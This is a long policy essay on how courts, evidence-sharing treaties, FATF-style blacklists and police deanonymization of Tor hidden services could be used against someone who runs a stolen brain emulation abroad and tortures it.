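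Getting hold of the accused is harder. Raslan was living in Germany when the police arrested him. TRIAL International notes that many states cannot reach those suspected of crimes in Ukraine and mostly limit themselves to taking statements from refugees. Some countries try defendants in their absence, as a Belgian court did when it convicted a senior member of Islamic State. Convicting the absent buyer would restrict his travel, but he could go on running the woman from home.

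### Copies in several countries

If the buyer now starts runs in three countries, courts face a difficulty similar to one LoPucki described for software-controlled companies, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. If such a company has copies in three jurisdictions, one court can revoke the first copy's charter and another can seize the second's assets, but the third will keep operating. A company could also copy itself into a new country and dissolve in the old one, which may put it beyond the old country's courts.

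The woman's copies are victims rather than potential offenders like LoPucki's, but the legal difficulty is much the same, because a court that frees one copy does nothing for the other two. Prosecutors do gain an advantage because each copy is a separate victim. If one country acquits the buyer, another can still try him for what he did to a different copy.

If the buyer controls all three runs, a court that has him in custody can order him to pause them. This no longer works once he has sold the scan to other people or handed the servers to a company that only software controls. LoPucki argues that such companies are harder to deter because they have no human controller whom a government could threaten with prison. A court could still punish the buyer for setting the company up, but he might no longer be able to stop the runs.

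## How would investigators obtain evidence held abroad?

A court in the clinic's country may have jurisdiction over the buyer of the stolen scan, but most of the evidence against him is on a rented server in another country. Police in the clinic's country usually have to ask the other government for it through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another.

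### A request, step by step

Suppose the police have traced the buyer's payments to a hosting company in the lax state. They want the account records, the server logs and the contents of the disks.

1. An investigator drafts a request that sets out the facts, the law the suspect broke and the exact data the police need.
2. A prosecutor or judge approves it. The justice ministry then checks it, has it translated and sends it abroad.
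3. The other country's justice ministry compares the request with the treaty and with its own law, and may send it back for more detail.
4. A local prosecutor asks a local judge for an order or a search warrant.
5. The police serve the order on the company, which may challenge it in court.
6. Officials review the data and send it back the way the request came.

The fourth step requires the request to meet foreign standards of proof even if the crime has almost nothing to do with the foreign country. An example on Peter Swire's website is a burglary in Paris with a French suspect and a French victim. If the suspect used an American email service, the French request must meet the American search warrant standard of "probable cause".

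The usual estimate for requests to the United States is about ten months. Swire and the R Street Institute (2018) both give this figure, but R Street took it from a 2013 report by a presidential review group that included Swire, so the two sources are not independent. Other estimates are similar or longer. A Council of Europe committee found in 2013 and 2014 that replies took six to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*. A Canadian police witness testified that 18 months from start to finish was "not uncommon, sadly" (openparliament.ca).

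Most of these figures are old, but the process shows little sign of having become much faster. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) found that the American office handling foreign requests had made some progress since 2013 but still had a large backlog, trouble keeping staff and an outdated case management system. The official in charge of the office told Bloomberg Tax in 2024 that the number of requests had kept rising since the audit.

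The other government may also refuse. Treaties commonly allow this if the offence is political, if the request looks like persecution for someone's race or opinions, or if helping would harm the state's sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". A country that earned much of its income from hosting emulations might decide that investigating its largest host would harm those interests.

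### When only one country calls it a crime

Many states also require dual criminality, which means they help another state only if the act is a crime in both. Officials ask whether the suspect would have broken their own law by doing the same thing at home, so the two countries can give the offence different names. Torturing a digital person would fail this test in the lax state, because under its law the buyer only rented a computer and ran a program on it. A judge there would have no legal basis for a warrant, even if he found the buyer's conduct repulsive.

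Some treaties require dual criminality only for coercive measures such as searches. Under such a treaty, officials in the lax state could still interview a willing witness or send a public company record, but could not force the host to hand over its disks.

Governments have good reason to keep this condition, because without it a country could enlist foreign police against people who insulted its king or left its official religion. Investigators of the stolen scan would do better to seek evidence in countries that share the prohibitions. The buyer's bank, his email provider and the customers who bought the woman's work may all be in such countries, even if the server is not.

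### What the Budapest Convention adds

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, reduces the problem of dual criminality by requiring its members to outlaw the same acts, including illegal access to computers, interference with data, computer fraud and child sexual abuse images. It had 82 parties in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include the United States and Japan but not China, Russia or India. The treaty has also influenced countries outside it. By December 2025, 134 states had computer offences broadly in line with it, up from 70 in 2013 (Council of Europe, 2026).

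A lax state may therefore be willing to help with the theft of a scan even if it doesn't care what the thief did with it. Help is most likely if an outsider hacked the clinic, since that is illegal access almost everywhere. The employee in the example is harder to charge because he was entitled to use his password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the main federal hacking law, because he was allowed to use the database. Treaties also let states narrow the offence. When Azerbaijan joined the newer UN cybercrime treaty, it limited illegal access to cases where the offender breaches security measures, according to the entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

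Data interference is no better for this purpose. The offence means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data without the right to do so, and copying a scan does none of these. A prosecutor could argue that the buyer alters the woman's data whenever he runs her, because she forms new memories. But that argument needs a rule that the right to alter the data belongs to her, and no existing cybercrime treaty contains one.

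| Act | Existing offence that may apply | What new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker downloads a scan from the clinic | Illegal access | Perhaps a heavier penalty |
| An employee copies it with his own password | Breach of confidentiality or trade-secret law, in some countries | A ban on copying a scan without consent |
| A buyer keeps the scan on a disk | Handling stolen goods, where the law treats data as property | A ban on possessing an unauthorized scan |
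| The buyer starts a run | Usually none | A ban on running a scan without consent |
| The buyer tortures the digital person | None that recognises her as the victim | A torture offence that covers emulations |
| The buyer demands money from her family to stop | Extortion | Little or nothing |

Prosecutors could request evidence of the theft or extortion and hope that it also proves the torture, but they might not be allowed to use it for that purpose. A model law from the UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC (2022), limits the use of evidence obtained through a request, and many treaties let the state that supplies evidence restrict its use to the purpose stated in the request. The lax state could hand over the server logs for the hacking trial and forbid their use in a torture trial.

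The convention also addresses the risk that data will disappear while officials correspond. Under Article 29, one party can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting party prepares a full request. Article 35 requires every party to have a contact point available day and night. Preservation normally doesn't depend on dual criminality. However, a party may reserve the right to refuse preservation for offences outside the convention's own list if it expects to refuse disclosure later. The lax state might therefore preserve the logs even if it later declined to send them.

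A preservation request would not stop the run, however. It could also create another copy of the victim, because a host would probably preserve a changing disk by taking a snapshot. Laws against copying scans would need an exception for investigators, along with rules on who may hold these snapshots and when to delete them.

Article 32 lets police in one member state read data stored in another without asking that state's government, but only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority to disclose them voluntarily consents. If the buyer's business partner shared the account and turned against him, the partner could log in while police watched. It is unclear whether the woman on the server could give the same consent, because her own country might let her disclose her own data, while the lax state would treat her as part of the data.

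### The Second Protocol

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let investigators ask a foreign company directly for subscriber information, such as the name and address on an account. That could identify the buyer within weeks. The treaty text, published in the UK government's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), gives the company 30 days to answer before investigators turn to its government. For traffic data, which show when a server communicated and with whom, investigators would still need the other government to enforce their order. That government would have up to 45 days to serve the order, and the company would have another 45 to comply.

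Investigators would still need ordinary mutual legal assistance to obtain the contents of the disks, except in an emergency, when the contact points can seek stored data without a formal request. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of a "natural person", a phrase lawyers use to distinguish human beings from companies. The protocol was not written with emulations in mind, so a digital person might not qualify for the procedure she needs most unless states amended the definition or agreed to interpret it broadly.

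The protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications and had four by November 2026, with 52 signatories. Hungary and Costa Rica ratified it most recently, in February and April.

The convention's first protocol, from 2003, may be a better model for new offences. It requires its members to outlaw racist and xenophobic propaganda online, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The United States did not join the protocol because of its free speech protections, but it remained in the main convention. A similar protocol on digital persons could begin with the states willing to join. Its members would meet the dual criminality requirement when requesting evidence from each other, but not when requesting it from the lax state.

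### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a broader treaty with more potential members, including China and Russia. States began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) counted 95 signatures in early November 2026 and three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The convention will take effect 90 days after the fortieth party joins, so it is a long way from being in force. The United States declined to sign at the Hanoi ceremony, according to The Record.

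The UN Convention against Cybercrime resembles the Budapest Convention in its offences, its preservation requests and its round-the-clock contact network. It also requires members to cooperate in gathering electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which it defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A country could make the torture of digital persons qualify by setting a high enough penalty, even though the treaty never mentions them. But members may still refuse help for lack of dual criminality, meaning that the conduct isn't a crime under their own law, so a state that hasn't outlawed such torture could join the treaty and send no evidence.

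During the negotiations, the UN human rights office and groups such as Human Rights Watch objected to the same flexibility that would help here. They warned that governments could call peaceful criticism or same-sex relationships serious crimes and ask other states for evidence about the people involved. The treaty has a general human rights clause and lets states refuse requests that look like persecution, but it leaves many surveillance safeguards to each country's law. Digital persons could also be targeted this way. If an exiled dissident ran as an emulation on a foreign server, her former government could describe her as a stolen copy and ask for the records that showed where she was.

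Some governments already want to extend the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft with a catch-all clause for intentional unlawful acts that use computer systems and cause substantial harm. The clause could cover the torture of a digital person, but it could also cover almost anything a government disliked. Norway opposes new offences for crimes in which using a computer makes no material difference, and Britain first wants proof that the convention and other international agreements leave a gap. A narrow offence of torturing an emulation would do well on both tests, since nobody can commit it without a computer and no treaty clearly forbids it. However, the convention's members can't adopt a supplementary protocol until there are at least 60 of them.

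The early ratifications show that a state can join the treaty without accepting all of its common offences. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it says conflict with Sharia, its laws and its social values. It may well punish the same conduct under other laws. But if states opt out of articles that protect children, some would surely opt out of one against abusing software.

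### Going straight to the company

Investigators can avoid much of this if the host is a company that must obey their own courts or those of a friendly state. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a US warrant for data it controls, wherever the data are stored. If the buyer had rented a server in the lax state from an American cloud company, American prosecutors could order the company to produce its records without asking the lax state. A conflicting local law might give the company grounds to object.

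The act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each side's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other. The first, with the United Kingdom, took effect in 2022, and one with Australia followed in 2024. The British agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It does not require that the conduct also be a crime in the United States, so British police could use it to investigate offences against digital persons even if Congress had not yet passed laws against them. But they can't target Americans or people in the United States, so they would need mutual legal assistance if the buyer lived in Ohio.

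Since 18 August 2026, the European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judicial authority in one member state to order a provider's representative in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers cloud and hosting companies, and a foreign provider that offers services in the EU must appoint a representative there. Denmark is the only member state outside the scheme. Authorities can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains. Companies that ignore an order to produce data risk a fine of up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today*.

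Dual criminality still applies in part of the scheme. When an order seeks content, the authorities usually have to notify the country where they serve it, and that country can object that the act is not a crime under its law. It can't raise this objection for certain categories of serious crime, including kidnapping, human trafficking and computer-related crime. A member state that classified holding a stolen copy as kidnapping might therefore get evidence from a less protective member state that accepted the classification.

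Bird & Bird point out that the regulation applies only to data already stored when the order arrives. This includes a brain scan on a disk, old logs and saved states. But the police can't use the order to make a host record what happens to the woman from then on. If the buyer kept no logs and restored her to her first awakening after each session, the order might produce proof that he ran her but no evidence of the torture.

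The eight-hour deadline applies to imminent threats to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. The regulation doesn't say "natural person" here, so a digital person has a better chance of qualifying than under the Second Protocol, though the EU's courts would have to decide. The company could send account records and logs within eight hours, but probably not a whole brain scan.

On the day the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states. Even when the system works, it reaches only companies that could lose business or assets in Europe. A bulletproof host in the lax state can ignore an order, and a private server has no hosting company to receive one.

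### What a delay costs the victim

The time a digital person experiences while officials wait for a reply is the delay multiplied by her speed relative to a human's. If a request takes ten months and she runs at 1,000 times human speed, she lives through about 830 years. Nobody knows whether emulations could run that fast, so the figure illustrates the risk rather than forecasting it. The table also includes a run at a hundredth of human speed and one at 260 times human speed, the speed Hanson imagined.

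| Delay | At 1/100 of human speed | At 260 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (EU emergency order) | 5 minutes | 87 days | 11 months |
| 10 days (ordinary EU order) | 2.4 hours | 7 years | 27 years |
| 10 months (estimate for the United States) | 3 days | 217 years | 833 years |
| 24 months (top of the Council of Europe range) | 1 week | 520 years | 2,000 years |

If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, she would spend almost a year of her own time with the buyer even under the EU's emergency procedure. A ten-month wait would last about three days for her if she ran at a hundredth of human speed.

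A speed limit on emulations would not necessarily reduce the total harm. Hardware that could run one copy at 1,000 times human speed might instead run 1,000 copies at normal speed. Ten months would then still contain 833 years of experience, spread over 1,000 victims. The buyer could also reset a single fast copy at the end of each day she experiences. She would not remember centuries of captivity, but she would live through her first day with him about 300,000 times.

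The worst figures probably apply to runs in commercial data centres, which investigators can at least send an order. A sadist with a small private machine may escape every procedure described here, but he would probably have to run his victim more slowly.

Ordering the host to pause the run would spare her more suffering than speeding up delivery of the evidence. A paused emulation experiences nothing, so once the host had saved her state, officials could spend ten months on the paperwork without prolonging her suffering. Current preservation orders protect data from deletion but don't require a host to stop a program, so countries would have to create this power. Officials would need to use it quickly, and they would sometimes make mistakes. A digital person working happily for a legitimate employer would lose ten months of contact with her family and friends if she were paused by mistake,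 and a hostile government could request pauses to silence people. A court could limit both dangers by reviewing each pause within a few days and ordering the host to restart the run if the evidence was weak.

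## Could a country that shelters abusers be pressured to stop?

The clinic's investigators will get little help from the lax state as long as its government sees nothing wrong with what the buyer is doing. Other governments could try to penalize the state for that stance. The best-known precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has no binding treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone, but most governments have changed their banking laws to meet its standards.

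### How a list without legal force works

FATF publishes 40 Recommendations. A country that follows them makes money laundering a crime, requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, finds out who really owns companies, and helps foreign investigators. Roughly once a decade, officials from other countries come to check. They grade the country's laws and institutions against each recommendation, then grade how well the system achieves 11 practical goals (Legal 500, *A Passing Grade With Homework*, 2026).

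FATF can put countries with poor results on one of two public lists. The grey list is for governments that have promised to fix their problems by an agreed date. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries in June. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The black list is for countries with more serious failings and contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

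Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on FATF's grey list. Its government agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, company ownership and prosecutions, and FATF removed the country after inspectors visited to confirm the reforms, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

A listing hurts a country through the banks that handle its payments. Suppose an importer in a grey-listed country pays a supplier in dollars. Her bank probably has no American branch, so it sends the payment through an account at an American bank, its correspondent. American rules require the correspondent to assess the foreign bank, including the anti-money-laundering controls of the country where it operates. A grey-listing gives the correspondent a reason to ask more questions, hold payments longer and charge more, though it does not require extra checks on every customer.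 If the account earns little, closing it, which bankers call de-risking, may be cheaper than monitoring it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) points out that investors may also treat the list as a rough guide to risk and take their money elsewhere.

### What a listing costs

In 2000 and 2001, according to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, reviewers measured 47 countries and territories against 25 criteria, and FATF put 23 of them on its first blacklist. All 23 had come off by October 2006, which suggests that the blacklist worked, but some of them were under other pressure too. The United States had imposed its own embargo on the Pacific island of Nauru, for example, so Nauru's reforms are poor evidence of what the list could do alone.

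Economists have since tried to measure the cost of a listing, and their estimates vary widely. One of the highest comes from an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold, which found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Badly run countries are more likely to be listed, but they would also lose investors anyway. To separate the two effects, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 control variables, such as exchange rates and American interest rates, and used a statistical method called lasso to keep only those that helped to predict either the inflows or the listings.

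A fall that large would be about as bad as a typical quarterly fall in countries hit by the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, which is hard to believe because grey-listing doesn't forbid anything. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from grey-listings, so a few bad cases could have strongly influenced the estimate. It shrinks to 4.8% in a window of one quarter on either side of the announcement, and inflows tended to recover soon afterwards.

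In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a smaller fall in flows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. As a check, they compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, when little else about a country should have changed, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after delisting, perhaps because banks that have closed correspondent accounts are slow to open new ones. Developing countries and those most open to trade and foreign capital lost the most.

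The political scientist Julia Morse proposed an explanation for such losses in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). In what she calls market enforcement, FATF provides information about a country, and banks and investors punish it for their own reasons. She argues that this can work when investors trust the assessor and the country competes for their money. She estimated that bank inflows fell by about 15% in listed countries, but this estimate rests on only ten of them, because the others lacked data for some control variables. Without those controls, the regression can include all 47 countries that FATF listed in the period, and the estimated fall shrinks to about 2%, too little to distinguish from chance.

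Several of the older studies that Kida and Paetzold review also found that listing had little effect. Kudrle saw no systematic effect on 38 tax havens, and Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on total bank flows across 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found 7% to 10% fewer international payments going into listed countries, but no consistent change in payments coming out. Banks may rely less on the lists than governments suppose, because they can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. A listed country that depends heavily on foreign banks seems likely to suffer a modest loss rather than a financial crisis.

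Governments may still give in because they expect a listing to do more harm than it would. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for the German development agency GIZ, notes that people have used stories of economic harm to get governments to comply. A finance minister has to decide whether to support a reform before anyone knows what a listing would cost, so an exaggerated threat can be enough. A new list for digital persons would not have a reputation for causing economic harm at first.

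### Changes in law and changes in crime

FATF has changed laws, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced crime. CoinGeek reported that, by FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. In October 2026, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results, which concern financial flows, don't show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering.

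In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system intercepts less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. His calculation relies on rough guesses about how much criminals earn, and it can't count crimes that the rules deterred. But even if the system intercepts ten times as much as he estimated, criminals keep about 99% of their money. The United States recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets between 2021 and 2025, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). That is about $3.6 billion a year, while UN estimates put criminal income worldwide in the trillions.

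A new law alone would give the woman on the server some help, even if the lax state's parliament passed it only to please foreign evaluators. The law would satisfy dual criminality, so a local judge could issue a warrant, but it would not make the police look for her.

### Paper compliance, collateral damage and lenience

A poor country can copy a model law within months, but training investigators and judges takes years. A government in a hurry to get off FATF's list will concentrate on what evaluators can see. Critics also question how FATF chooses its targets. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) disputes the common assumption that FATF's evaluations and sanctions are infallible, and says researchers have written little about the politics and biases behind the lists.

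Much of the harm from a listing can fall on people who have not laundered money. Families who live on money from relatives abroad rely on the same correspondent accounts as launderers do, and a charity may find that no bank will send its funds into a war zone. FATF has responded by telling banks to target their checks more carefully. In its October statement on Myanmar, it said that stricter checks should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances. In June it added humanitarian exemptions to its recommendation on terrorist sanctions, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). But banks have little reason to change, because a bank risks a fine if it lets a bad payment through and faces no penalty for refusing legitimate ones.

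FATF has also changed its evaluations to give more weight to results than to statutes. Countries in the current round get three years to carry out the most important reforms (FATF, 2025). Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria have taken part in FATF meetings as guests. In October 2026, members agreed to tailor assessments to countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

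The charge that FATF goes easy on powerful states is harder to answer. No G7 country is on either of FATF's lists. Neither is Russia, though FATF suspended its membership in 2023 and the European Union has put it on its own blacklist. FATF again made no new decision on Russia at its February meeting, according to Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). The EU has had similar trouble blacklisting its own friends. In 2019 the European Commission proposed a more independent list that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but the member states rejected it within a month, according to Zerden's *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (2022).

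### The United States as a test

The United States helped found FATF and punishes foreign banks for money laundering, but it is also a convenient place to own a company in secret. In 2016 FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* found "serious gaps" in access to information about who owned American companies. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to give the Treasury that information. JD Supra explained that in March 2024 FATF raised the country's grade on company ownership from non-compliant, the lowest, to largely compliant, partly because of the new law.

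A year later, the Treasury exempted American companies. The exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that had been required to report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026), which summarizes a report by Congress's audit office. The Treasury has since made the exemption permanent and says it will delete the information it collected about Americans, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026).

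FATF published its next evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. It criticized the exemption and noted that lawyers, accountants and estate agents were still outside the full rules. But it rated the country's performance high or substantial on nine of the 11 practical goals, and found that the country fully or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations. FATF gave the United States three years to fix the main problems and put it under enhanced follow-up. This requires extra reporting but is different from being put on the grey list.

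This may not have been favouritism. The grey list is mainly for countries that do badly across the board, and ABC Color reports that American authorities won 6,441 convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025. However, the scoring lets good policing offset secrecy that criminals anywhere can use. Washington also abandoned the reform only a year before the evaluators' visit, so the prospect of a bad evaluation evidently didn't worry it much. Years of criticism from FATF may have helped the law pass Congress, but they did not stop the Treasury from exempting American companies four years later. Market enforcement would be weak against the United States in any case, because foreign banks need their correspondent accounts in New York more than the banks there need their business.

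### A blacklist for digital persons

No comparable body exists for digital persons, and the literature on emulation does not seem to contain a detailed proposal for one. The quickest start would be to use FATF itself, which already deals with some crimes that have captive victims. In October 2026 it approved a report on scam compounds, where gangs force captives to defraud strangers online. It also urged Myanmar to deal with the fraud and scam operations there, and National Law Review reports that FATF will consider countermeasures if the country has not made more progress by February 2027. A host who sells the work of stolen copies would similarly be profiting from forced labor. Another precedent is online child sexual exploitation, which 75% of the countries that FATF surveyed now include in their national assessments of money-laundering risk, according to The Tribune's *Fraud fight tops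 FATF agenda as global network meets in Mexico City*. Governments could add forced runs to these assessments and require banks to report payments that appear to come from them. But FATF's evaluators specialize in finance, so they would be of little help with torture that isn't done for profit.

States that had enacted the three prohibitions could instead form a club, as the G7 countries and a few others did with FATF. It would need engineers and neuroscientists as well as lawyers, and someone to speak for digital persons, perhaps emulations living lawfully in the member states. A short first standard could require members to make all three acts crimes, let courts order a host to pause a run within hours, answer foreign requests by a deadline, maintain a safe place to restart rescued victims, and require commercial hosts to know who their customers are.

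Evaluators could read a country's statutes, time its replies to foreign requests and ask how often police had inspected its hosts. They could also test the hosts directly by posing as customers with a stolen scan and counting how many hosts agreed to run it. They wouldn't need a real scan, because the hosts' replies would be enough. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman did something similar with banks, approaching them as fictitious clients with suspicious backgrounds, and found some willing to serve them, including in the largest financial centres.

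Evaluators could not count the victims, however, because a country whose police find no tortured emulations may have none, or its police may not be looking. A government that investigated seriously would report more cases than one that did nothing, so the grade should not get worse with each case. Abuse on private servers in cellars would hardly affect the grade. This gap is tolerable because the list is meant to change what governments do, and a government is not sheltering an offender it has no means of finding.

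Foreign governments could put pressure on a listed country through several things its hosts depend on.

| Dependence | What other states could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Make banks scrutinize or refuse payments to the country's hosts | Misses abusers who sell nothing, and hosts may take cryptocurrency |
| Chips | Require export licences or refuse sales | Slow, because chips already in the country keep working |
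| Cloud services | Make large providers close their data centres there | Customers can move their runs to local hosts |
| Network links | Cut or restrict the country's connections | Hurts everyone there and makes rescue harder |

Banking pressure may not be enough if the lax state earns a lot from hosting. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate implies that a country with an annual output of $10 billion would lose about $33 million to $65 million in inflows per quarter. Some of those inflows would be loans, so the real cost would be lower. A few large data centres could bring in more than the country would lose.

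Restricting chip exports looks more promising because few companies can make advanced chips, and a shortage would directly reduce what the country can earn from hosting. Exporters would need to know where their chips ended up, perhaps through a registry. Cutting network links would be the worst choice, since it could trap victims with their captors and prevent anyone from sending the victims' saved states to safety.

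These measures could also hurt digital persons who live lawfully in the listed country, because they need working computers as much as humans need food. Exemptions for replacement parts would serve the same purpose as FATF's humanitarian exemptions, although dishonest hosts could claim them too. The threat of a listing might also lead hosts to delete stolen copies before inspectors arrived. To discourage this, the club could give governments credit for each victim they handed over intact, and members could offer lighter sentences to hosts who surrendered the copies they were running by a deadline.

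### What the major states would have to agree on

FATF could begin with a few countries because its founders controlled much of the world's banking. A similar club to protect digital persons would need the main countries in the chip supply chain, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It would also need China, because otherwise a listed country could buy Chinese chips and settle its bills through Chinese banks.

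The members would have to take the possibility of torture seriously enough to give up some sales, open their own hosts to testing by foreign evaluators, and apply the rules to allies. They wouldn't have to agree on whether emulations should vote or own property, or be certain that emulations are conscious. If the United States or China were sheltering abusers, a blacklist would probably have little effect.

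A major state might join because it could keep a lawful emulation industry and lose only the customers who wanted to use people against their will. It would lose little if willing emulations worked for about the same price as stolen ones. If stolen emulations were much cheaper, companies in member states would have to compete with forced labour in any country that stayed out, and their governments would be under pressure to leave.

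## How do police find servers whose location is hidden?

A blacklist only works against a country that governments can identify. If the buyer of the stolen scan runs the woman on a Tor hidden service, governments won't know which country the server is in, and it may be their own. Investigators have been finding hidden servers for more than a decade, mostly in cases of child sexual abuse material, and court records describe how they did it.

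### How a hidden service conceals its location

Every computer on the internet has an IP address, a number that other computers use to send it data. Police who know a website's IP address can usually identify the company that hosts it. Tor hides these addresses by passing traffic through relays. There are about 8,000 relays around the world, according to heise online's *Boystown investigations*. A user's software encrypts each message at least three times and sends it through three relays. Only the first relay receives the user's IP address, and only the last receives the website's.

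With an ordinary website, this protection covers only the visitor. A hidden service also puts three relays in front of the server, so neither side learns where the other is. Visitors see only a string of characters ending in ".onion". But as Judge Patti Saris (2016) explained in *United States v. Anzalone*, the site still sits on a normal server with a normal IP address. The hosting company has the machine in a rack and a customer who uses it, even if the company doesn't know what the machine is for.

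Police have seldom needed to break Tor itself. Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*, examined documents from 136 court cases and found that investigators relied mainly on users' mistakes. Technical attacks were less common but could expose many people at once, and attacks on the Tor protocol were exceptionally rare. Court cases cover only people the police caught, so the study can't show how many careful operators they missed.

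### Four takedowns

Playpen was a forum for child abuse images that Steven Chase, a Florida man, started in August 2014. He misconfigured the server, which exposed its IP address. A foreign police force noticed and told the FBI, according to the BBC's *Child abuse site creator jailed for 30 years*. In January 2015 the FBI took a warrant to the hosting company in North Carolina and copied the site. It arrested Chase a month later, moved the copy to a government server in Virginia and kept the forum open from 20 February to 4 March. Under another warrant, it sent visitors' computers a program that reported their real IP addresses. The FBI identified more than 1,300 addresses under that warrant alone, according to Steffensen (2016) in *The FBI Operated a Child Porn Website for Nearly Two Weeks*.

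The website Welcome to Video sold abuse videos for bitcoin from a server in South Korea. American tax investigators followed payments through bitcoin's public ledger of transactions to the administrator and then to the server. The US Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide* says that police arrested Jong Woo Son and seized the server in March 2018. Police used customer records on the server to find customers in other countries.

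The investigation file on Boystown, a forum with 400,000 registered users, refers to a timing analysis. German reporters found that police had chatted with a suspected administrator over Ricochet, a messaging program that uses Tor. Since the investigators knew exactly when they had sent each message, they could watch several hundred relays for data of a similar size arriving at the same moment. This led them to the first relay the suspect was using. A Frankfurt court then ordered the phone company Telefónica to identify the customers who were connecting to that relay, according to Security Affairs' *Tor Project commented on deanonymizing technique*. heise online says that this would only have produced a short list of suspects, and that police still had to prove which of them ran the forum.

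Kidflix was a streaming service with 1.8 million users between April 2022 and March 2025, when German and Dutch police seized its server. Investigators identified 1,393 suspects by analysing payments, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Dismantles Kidflix* (2025). Europol's announcement did not explain how they located the server.

| Site | Countries involved | Arrests announced | Children identified or rescued |
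|---|---|---|---|
| Playpen | United States, with leads sent abroad through Europol and FBI offices | At least 350 in the US and 520 in the investigation abroad | At least 55 American children and 186 in the investigation abroad |
| Welcome to Video | South Korea, United States, Britain and Germany, with leads sent to 38 countries | The operator and 337 users | At least 23 |
| Boystown | Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia, Canada and the United States, with one arrest in Paraguay | 4 at first | No count announced with the arrests |
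| Kidflix | Germany, the Netherlands and more than 30 others | 79 | 39 |

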